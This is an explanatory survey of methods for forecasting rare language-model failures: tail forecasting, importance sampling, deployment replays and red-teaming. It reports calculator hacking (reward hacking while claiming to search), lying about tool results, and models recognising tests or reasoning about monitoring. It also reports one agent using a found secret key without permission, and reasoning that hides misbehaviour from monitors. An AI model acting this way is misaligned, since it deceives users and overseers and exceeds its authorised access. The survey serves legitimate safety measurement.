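An assistant might answer one question wrongly once in a hundred tries and another once in a billion, yet answer both correctly when each is tested once. The probability that a question produces a wrong answer is called its elicitation probability. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small set of test questions to forecast the highest in a much larger set.

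The tester first estimates the elicitation probability p of each test question and converts it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, from −2.44 at p = 10^−5 to −1.93 at 10^−3 and 0.37 at one half. The tester then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line to them,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ. Among 1,000 questions, that share is about 1 in 1,000 at the highest score and 1 in 100 at the tenth highest. Finally, the tester extends the line to a share of 1/n and converts the score at that point back into a probability. The result is a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n questions.

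Suppose the billing team measures how likely each of 1,000 questions is to draw a forbidden refund promise. The highest probability is 10^−3 and the tenth highest is 10^−5. If the line runs through these two points, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the exponent by 3/5. The highest probability is therefore forecast to be 10^−1.8, or 1.6%, among 10,000 questions and about 8% among 100,000. Among a million customer questions, the team would expect the worst to draw a forbidden promise about 22% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the worst test question.

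The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, and in one of these, the Gumbel, log S falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues expected this pattern by analogy with how regularly a model's errors shrink during training. The analogy motivates the line but doesn't prove it, so the main evidence for it is the accuracy of its forecasts.

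The same line also gives a forecast of the chance of at least one failure in n conversations:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure in a month can be high even if no single question is likely to cause one. If each of a million conversations that month had a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. Another model wrote 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and the researchers calculated how likely each tested model was to reply with one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried,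 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, forecast too low a value 72% of the time.

The average error across all test-set sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of those forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error this large made little practical difference. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test questions to 1.3 with 1,000. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average error there was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

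An independent test on real prompts, reported in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), was less encouraging. It used toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which Schwarzer and Niekum chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest probability among 2,050 prompts.

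Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the forecast assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the test data and that the test set includes the kinds of input that will score highest in use. The second assumption can fail even when the team draws its test questions at random from real use. Suppose the billing assistant is most likely to fail with people closing a dead relative's account, who make up 0.1% of conversations. A random set of 900 has a 41% chance of containing none of them, while 90,000 conversations contain about 90. If the test set has none, all ten of the highest scores come from ordinary questions, and the line describes only those questions.

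Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model itself until the line fits. On the toxic prompts, this cut the forecast's squared error to about a third, with little change to the model. But the training requires scores for sets of inputs as large as the deployment it simulates, so it helps mainly when a team has to make many forecasts.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence because software can calculate it directly. An assistant can promise a forbidden refund in countless wordings, so the billing team would have to sample many replies to each question and judge each one. If the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, 500 sampled replies will contain no failure 95% of the time.

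Such low probabilities seem to be common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without wording meant to get around their safety training. For each request, the table compares a single reply, made by choosing the most probable token at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
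|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A judge decided which replies were harmful, and its mistakes may explain part of the increase. If it flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The much lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the judge's error rate on their replies was well below one in 10,000.

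Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, applied to the replies to one fixed question, to estimate these probabilities with fewer samples. The tester samples replies from an altered model q that fails more often than the original model p, then weights each failure by how much less likely the original was to write it:

P(failure) ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ)

Here x₁ to x_k are the sampled replies, and h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model promises a forbidden refund in 100 of 1,000 replies, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to write each of those 100 replies. The original's estimated failure rate is 100/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about a million replies to produce ten such failures.

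To make the altered model, the researchers compute the average difference between the original's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes makes harmful replies more likely. Adding too much of it, however, produces replies that the original would hardly ever write, which makes the weights erratic. The researchers therefore blend the two models' probabilities, or let the altered model write only the first few tokens before the original takes over. They choose the settings by searching on a tenth of the requests.

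The method generally matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. Five hundred samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in reply to harmless but leading questions, which are closer to a billing assistant's failures. But the researchers could only check probabilities that 10,000 ordinary samples can measure. Even at 1 in 1,000, that many samples contain only about ten failures, which leaves a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The method also produced figures as low as 5 × 10^−12, which nobody can check by ordinary sampling.

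The altered model must also be able to produce every kind of failure that the original can. If it often promises forbidden refunds but almost never misreads a date, most runs will contain no misread dates and the estimate will be too low. In a rare run, a misread date will appear with a very large weight and make the estimate far too high. The formula is still correct on average over many runs, but the team normally does only one run.

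*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger errors for Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B. The method's estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129% for three categories of harmful request. In the first two categories, however, the altered model gave harmful replies no more often than the original, so ordinary sampling would probably have done better. The test therefore mainly shows that the method can fail when the tester doesn't find a good altered model.

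Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that samples only from the original model. Their program writes many replies in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy partial replies that seem to be heading for a failure and drop some of the ordinary ones. It adjusts the weights so that the total probability stays correct. Its errors in the same three categories were 14–26%. It is also more accurate when the definition of failure changes. In an experiment with a small story-writing model, they lowered the threshold for counting a story as toxic after they had finished sampling. The altered-model method's error rose from 3% to 58%, because its samples were concentrated on stories that met the old definition. The new method's error was at most 14%.

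Few teams could use either approach on a billing assistant today. Both need access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model don't usually have, and the experiments covered only single replies. The altered model also requires examples of the failure. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a failure with probability μ appears only about once in every 1/μ ordinary runs, so the team might have to write the examples itself.

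A precise estimate also applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of the requests 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% in the worst rewording. They then used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst cases in the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request in the 70% also had a version in the 30%. Forecasting responses to entirely new requests would be harder.

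Judge error limits all of these methods, because each estimates the chance that the judge flags a reply, rightly or wrongly. With a judge whose specificity is 0.98, a question that the assistant never gets wrong would have an estimated elicitation probability of about 2%. For failures as rare as 1 in 100,000, the team needs an almost perfect oracle, such as a rule that compares amounts with the account record.

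### Concentrating tests where failures cluster

A team can also apply importance sampling to the questions rather than the replies. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this with school maths problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. "Five nines" means 99.999% correct, or one failure in 100,000. Without importance sampling, estimating that failure rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about ten million runs.

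The study turned nine problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions, and tested three small models. Most failures clustered on a few values. In one version of a problem, a juggler has 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. The fraction 2/7 appeared in 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on that template. In one failure, the model calculated 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24.

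A search program starts with every value equally likely. After each round, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in failures, so after ten rounds many more tests fall where the model is weak. The program then weights each failure by P/Q, where P is the original probability of that version of the problem and Q is its probability after the changes. The program also draws a fixed share of its tests from the original distribution. With a share of 10%, no weight can exceed ten, and the tests may still find a weakness that the search missed.

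The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, but only when the researchers scored the majority vote of 16 answers. On the same template, the saving fell to about threefold with eight answers and close to nothing with four. Most of the other savings were less than tenfold. Voting removes random slips and leaves the systematic errors, which are easier to target, but the billing assistant sends its customer the first answer it writes, without a vote. Despite the paper's title, the precise estimates were for failure rates of roughly 0.01% and above. For models that never failed on a template, the researchers could only give an upper bound of about 5 in a million.

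The billing team could treat topic, tone and language as slots and search for combinations that often fail. It would need the operational profile to turn the results into a failure rate. The failures would probably cluster less sharply than in these maths problems, where the slots determine the whole question.

### The chance of an unseen kind of failure

So far the team has known what failure it is looking for, but it may also want to know how likely it is to encounter a kind it has never seen. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies ecologists' statistical methods to software testing, treating program behaviours as species.

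The central tool is the *Good–Turing estimator*. If f₁ kinds appeared exactly once in n tests, then

chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ f₁/n

Suppose the billing team runs 5,000 tests on a random sample of conversations and sorts the failures into kinds, 12 of which appear exactly once. The chance that the next test shows a new kind of failure is about 12/5,000, or 0.24%. To see why, imagine running the same tests in a random order. The last test shows a new kind only if no other test failed in the same way, which is true of 12 of the 5,000.

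At a million conversations a month, 0.24% is 2,400 conversations with a kind of failure that the tests never showed. The estimate gives no information about how serious those failures would be. It is also imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a mathematical guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n)

For 5,000 tests and 95% confidence, the guaranteed bound on the error is 7.2 percentage points, thirty times the estimate. The actual error is probably much smaller, because the bound has to hold for any distribution. Treating the 12 as an ordinary random count gives a rough range of 0.1% to 0.4%.

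Böhme tried the estimator on a program that reads image files. A fuzzer, a tool that tests a program with randomly altered inputs, ran 63.6 million tests in 12 hours without a crash. Each distinct route through the code counted as a kind of behaviour, and 447 routes had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new route on the next test was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was 0.8 in a million. A new kind of crash would also count as a new kind of behaviour, so these figures are estimated upper bounds on the chance that the next test reveals such a crash.

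A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many kinds remain unseen from the number that appeared once (f₁) and twice (f₂):

unseen kinds ≈ f₁² / (2f₂)

After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 routes, with 447 seen once and 70 seen twice. The formula gives about 1,430 unseen routes, for a total of about 6,370. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 routes and the estimated total had dropped to 5,408, so the early estimate was probably too high. This may be because the fuzzer concentrates on inputs that led it to new routes, while the formula assumes random sampling. Böhme found that the estimation errors shrank as testing continued.

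For the billing assistant, the estimate depends on the choice of categories as much as on the sampling. A computer can distinguish two routes through code, but a person has to decide whether wrong dates in a late-fee answer and a refund answer are one kind of failure or two. If the reviewers merge some of the 12 kinds that appeared once, the estimated chance of a new kind falls, although the assistant hasn't changed. The team should therefore write down its categories before it looks at the results. The estimator also gives zero if no kind appears exactly once. This happens in a sample with no failures, where the rule of three is the better guide.

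### Whether a list of failures can ever be complete

*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) argues that sorting failures into a complete list, with a fix for each entry, is impossible for language models in general but may be realistic within one fixed deployment.

Their negative result assumes a domain with an endless sequence of failures, in which any finite set of fixes that handles all the earlier failures still misses the next one. They prove that no finite set of fixes can cover every kind of failure in such a domain. The proof is short because the assumption is already close to the conclusion. It doesn't establish that open-ended use of a language model is such a domain, though that seems plausible. The result also gives every kind of failure equal weight, however rare, so an infinite number of uncovered kinds could together account for only one conversation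 in a billion.

The positive argument applies to a deployment with fixed users, tasks, documents, policies and standards for an acceptable answer, over a fixed period. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the list of possible failures in such a deployment is finite, or close enough. They cite evidence that a few categories account for most failures. One study sorted the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories. In another, two error types made up 86% of failures on a set of programming tasks.

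This evidence is weaker than it looks because one broad category can include many different kinds of failure. The more common of the two programming errors, at 64%, was a failed assertion, which usually means only that the code ran and gave a wrong answer. A billing team could put most of its failures under "wrong information" without learning how to fix any of them.

Arbuzov and colleagues also assume that the number of kinds found after T observed failures is at most

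A + σ ln T

where A and σ are constants for the deployment. They set σ at about 1.85, from the total number of categories in three published lists. If discovery actually keeps pace with this limit, finding five more kinds takes e^(5/1.85) ≈ 15 times as many observed failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. A billing team that had found 17 kinds in 1,000 failures would need about 15,000 failures to reach 22 kinds. At a failure rate of 0.2%, that means reviewing 7.5 million conversations.

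Nobody has yet measured whether discovery slows down this much. Arbuzov and colleagues also consider an alternative in which the number of kinds grows as a power of T, with an exponent of about 0.3. The same team would then need only about 2,400 failures to reach 22 kinds and 4,700 to reach 27. Published lists give only a final count of categories, which fits both curves. A team with a few thousand classified failures could compare the curves by counting the kinds in random subsets of 100, 200, 400 and so on.

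A second conditional result estimates how many fixes a deployment needs. If fixing the m most common of C kinds of failure removes a share ln m / ln C of the failures, then with 17 kinds, fixing the ten most common would remove about 81%. This figure applies to each difficult decision within a reply, so a long conversation with many such decisions would still fail more often than a short one.

### New kinds of use

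All of these methods extrapolate from a sample of inputs to more inputs from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the effect of one change in distribution in an experiment where users try to extract a password from a model. The squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled when the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attempts and the later prompts came from the other families.

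In another example, Böhme's fuzzer had executed 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes, and the statistical forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had changed the inputs it generated in response to what it had found. Customers can similarly change their behaviour when they discover something new that the assistant will do.

Suppose the billing company introduces instalment plans in June. The May sample contains no questions about instalments, so their elicitation probabilities cannot affect the forecast, and no instalment failure can appear among the 12 kinds seen once. The 0.24% chance of a new kind of failure applied only to conversations like those in May. In June, the first hundred customers who ask about a missed instalment might all get a wrong answer. Jones and colleagues suggest recalculating their forecast from live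 conversations, which would add the new questions once customers ask them. Deployment simulation, which replays recent real conversations with a new model, can also include questions missing from an old test set, but only after customers have asked them.

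## Replaying real conversations before release

A company that already runs an assistant has a large stock of real conversations to use as test inputs. In *deployment simulation*, the team removes one of the assistant's replies from each past conversation and has the new version write a replacement. The failure rate among the new replies serves as a forecast of the rate after release. The main evidence comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study that tried the method on four ChatGPT models in the GPT-5 series.

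### The procedure

Suppose the billing company wants to replace the model behind its assistant. The team picks customer messages at random from recent conversations. For each one, it keeps the message and everything before it, called the *prefix*, and discards the rest. The new model then writes the next reply in an environment as close as possible to the live one.

A language model searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the team's list, and the team adds any the model finds. For each kind, the team writes fixed instructions for a judge and counts the replies it flags. If the judge flags 30 of 100,000 replies for promising a forbidden refund, the forecast is 30 per 100,000. After the release, the team runs the same judges on real replies. It checks whether it missed a kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate rose or fell as predicted, and how close the forecast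 was.

The forecast is a rate per reply. If each conversation has three replies, 30 per 100,000 replies could mean up to 900 affected conversations among the assistant's million a month, or fewer if failures cluster in the same conversations. The forecast also predicts what the judge will flag, and because the same judge checks the result, the forecast can be accurate even if the judge mislabels replies.

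The replay stops after one reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Still, some failures take more than one turn to develop. Laban and colleagues found that models often answer too early and then stick to that answer. A replay can miss this failure because the earlier answers in the prefix come from the old model.

### How accurate the forecasts were

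The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A GPT-5 judge checked them for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine included inventing a tool's result and claiming to have finished a task.

Williams and colleagues compared the replays with OpenAI's existing test, a set of real prompts chosen because earlier models had responded badly to them. The comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content across three model changes, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the existing test did so in seven (54%).

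Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts drew no violations from either model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the replays' lead is smaller, with nine out of ten right against seven for the hard prompts. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the replays were right eight times and the hard prompts nine times, not much better than chance.

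Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be about 7 or 15. A team could instead assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The table compares the two forecasts for some of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

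| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast from replays | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues registered a test of the two forecasts before they saw the real rates. The test scored each forecast by how improbable the observed count was under that forecast, then averaged the scores over the 20 categories. The replays did better in 11 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66, where a value near zero would have favoured the replays). The study therefore does not support the claim that replays predict better overall than assuming no change.

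This scoring rule gives the most weight to common behaviours. The replays' large gain on lying about tools and their large loss on fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and each was larger than the net result for all 11 kinds of disallowed content combined. Because so few categories decided the result, the test is also only weak evidence that replays are no better.

The replays were closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. OpenAI emphasises the first group because large changes matter most for a release decision. But nobody knows in advance which categories will fall in that group, and the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all of them.

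The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also not all made before its release. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved their software after the release, and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Neither set convincingly beat the no-change forecast. The second set did beat forecasts based on the hard prompts (p = 0.006). The researchers then corrected an error that had made the hard prompts look worse than they were, which weakened the replays' advantage (p = 0.047). Because they corrected it after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the final result as confirmation.

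### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to do what its training rewards rather than what its developers wanted. Similarly, a billing assistant might tell a customer that it had looked up the late-fee policy when it had only used the search tool to add two charges.

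The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later simulated that release from older GPT-5 conversations, their automated search found it, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. This is the method's best result because the replays exposed a behaviour that nobody had listed in advance. It is also the only such result, and the behaviour was fairly common.

A search of real conversations after GPT-5.4's release found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues calculate that this rules out any new kind with a rate above about 1 in 35,000. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain 20 cases on average, and would contain fewer than ten only about 0.5% of the time. The calculation assumes that the search never misses a kind that occurs ten times or more, and one past success is weak evidence for this assumption.

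Although calculator hacking was by then on the list, its rate was the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The replays predicted a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, and the real rate rose to 35.2, which is 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. The error then splits into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / real rate)

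All the rates are for the new model, and only the one marked "real" comes from live use. The ratio of old to new prefixes measures the effect of changes in the conversations. The other ratio measures the effect of differences between the replay environment and the live service, because the model and the mix of conversations are the same for both of its rates.

Changes in the conversations alone would have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error in any category. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their software differed from the software that serves ChatGPT, a difference they have since corrected. Errors from the conversations and the environment can also partly cancel, so one accurate forecast doesn't prove that the environment was realistic.

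A team can reduce this problem by replaying the conversations with the old version as well. OpenAI did this for the GPT-5.6 system card, the model's safety report. It replayed the same prefixes with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and forecast the change between them, including a fall of about 30% in false claims to have completed work.

Replays understated the harassment rate for both GPT-5.2 (37.6 per 100,000, against a real rate of 56.0) and GPT-5.4 (36.5, against 63.4). Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the relative change between the two replays gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to the real rate than 36.5 is. The same correction would have made the forecast for sexual content worse, so it doesn't always help.

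The GPT-5.6 system card also shows how easily the last step of the method can fail. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but then changed its software so much that it couldn't fairly compare them with the real rates. The billing team should keep a copy of the judges and replay software it used for each forecast, at least until it has compared that forecast with the real rates.

The replay should probably also use recent conversations. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. Some of this variation came from changes to the system prompt and other adjustments made in the same weeks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changes in the conversations.

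### Whether the model recognises a test

A model may also be less likely to recognise a replay as a test than a prompt written for testing. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will be too favourable. Williams and colleagues compared three measures of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify whole conversations as tests or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*.

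| Measure | Real traffic | Replays | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | within 2.6-fold of real traffic | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | within 2.6-fold of real traffic | 0.84–76.0% |

The classifier relied mostly on obvious cues in the ordinary tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called `solution.py`. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

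The comparison makes replays look somewhat better than they are. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model has to continue from another model's replies, which it might detect as unusual. The ordinary tests were also mostly artificial, and OpenAI points out that many of its other tests already use real prompts. Still, the gap is large enough to concern a billing team that tests only with invented customers.

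### Agents and simulated tools

Replays are harder when the application can take actions. An agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files, databases and services that have changed since the original conversation. Running an untested model on the live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff, who use a coding agent called Codex. The imitator could consult four kinds of record:

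- the original conversation, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including any temporary breakdown;
- a copy of the program code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run commands;
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results;
- network services that it could read but not change.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge the real and simulated continuations in random order and asked which was real. Without the records, the judge mistook the simulation for the real continuation 11.6% of the time. With all the records, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, so the judge may have missed some patterns typical of its own output.

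The billing assistant needs much less. Its tools only read an account summary and search the policy documents, so the team can store both with each conversation and give the new version the same summary. If the new version searches for different words, the team can run that search on the stored documents. The replay then includes real faults in the records, such as a wrong date, which the invented results in Nubank's simulations would leave out.

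OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has the most detailed results for agents so far. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a fall of 53%. With counts this small, the true fall could plausibly be between 30% and 70%. In one of Astra's flagged runs, the user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read messages without asking.

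Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Replays may therefore be losing part of their advantage as models improve. Because a mixture of models produced the original traffic, OpenAI gives more weight to its realism test, in which a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. In tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the awareness it expressed doesn't explain the improvement.

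Awareness that Astra did not write down could still affect the results. The monitor relies largely on the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Flags may therefore have fallen partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour.

Models are much more likely to recognise specially built tests as tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41–51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about its alignment. In November, OpenAI reported still more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

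### Conversations that the replays leave out

A replay sample rarely includes every user. For the ChatGPT study, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business customers on the Enterprise plan, and outside developers. They also excluded conversations with attached files, which their software couldn't process. A program removed names and other identifying details from the rest, and the researchers published only totals.

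Similar exclusions could matter a great deal for the billing assistant. Customers who attach a photograph of their bill may ask harder questions than other customers, and a forecast that leaves them out would not apply to them. Removing personal details can also change the test. If a program deletes every date from a conversation about a 40-day-old late fee, the new version can't apply the 30-day rule. The team should replace such details with invented ones that are consistent across the messages and the account summary.

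Replays can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is about 10%. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The billing assistant sends three million replies a month, so it could make a mistake that rare 15 times a month. Importance sampling could let replays measure rarer failures, but not those that arise only when customers use a feature added after the old conversations took place.

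### Replays without private records

Outside researchers usually can't see a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat with three newer models. WildChat's users had agreed to publish their chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT traffic. Predictions from the WildChat replays about which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

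*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines the same idea in more detail with five models. Replaying WildChat conversations produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although the conversations predate the behaviour by more than a year. But 95% of the forecasts fell only within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were far larger, by a raw factor of about 37, in six categories connected with tools and longer tasks. That factor is hard to reconcile with the modest average error and may come from a few categories with very few cases. It is still plausible that forecasts are weaker in these six categories, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

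Outsiders also can't read most models' full reasoning, which the judges used to detect several kinds of deception. When the reasoning was hidden from the judge, the average error across the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll then replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models were also ranked using Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings almost matched. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have rated that company's models too highly. The similar rankings don't show that WildChat measures high-stakes behaviour, because common, minor faults may determine the order in both.

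A firm launching its first assistant has no past traffic to replay. WildChat might help it choose between two models, but the dataset doesn't include the firm's customers, their accounts or its refund policy. The firm's existing support service is a better source. The billing company could take the first message from each of several thousand old email threads and chats with staff, attach the account summary and policy from the day it was sent, and have the assistant reply.

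Customers' first messages are the safest part of these records to use, because later messages respond to what a member of staff said, not to the assistant. To test longer conversations, the firm could give a simulated customer the facts from a real case and adjust the simulation until its messages are about as short and incomplete as real ones. The firm could also have the assistant draft replies to new questions for a few weeks while staff keep writing the answers that customers receive.

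People may write differently to a machine than to a person, and some will ask an assistant things they would never have emailed about, so the results are better for finding faults than for forecasting a failure rate. The firm should still write down a forecast before the launch. It can then use its first few thousand real conversations to measure how far off the forecast was, and as the first prefixes for testing the next version.

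## Red-teaming and what its results can prove

Replays only repeat what past customers wrote, and most of them wanted help with a bill. Someone who wants the assistant to misbehave will try messages that no ordinary customer would send, and will keep changing them until one works. *Red-teaming* is a deliberate search for such inputs by people or programs. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a Prussian army war game in which red pieces stood for the enemy. NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers* distinguish red-teaming, in which testers try to get the application to break set limits, from field testing, which looks at what people encounter in regular use.

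### How an exercise runs

Before red-teaming starts, the team has to decide which failures it is looking for and what counts as one. The billing team might choose forbidden refund promises and disclosure of another customer's data. It then has to settle borderline cases, such as whether a reply that reveals only that an account exists counts as disclosure.

It also has to decide whether to test the model alone or the whole product. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's practice as imitating real attacks on complete systems. This choice matters for the billing assistant because it reads account records as well as messages. A tester with access to the whole product can check whether the assistant obeys instructions planted in a record, which a test of the model alone would miss.

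*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) repeats the criticism that in-house red teams are often too uniform and favour the developer's own list of harms. It describes a NIST pilot in autumn 2024 that any adult living in the United States could join. The 457 people who enrolled tried, for example, to make a meal planner give harmful advice and a television guide reveal spoilers. The billing team could recruit support staff, who know what customers try on them, along with a security specialist and some Spanish speakers.

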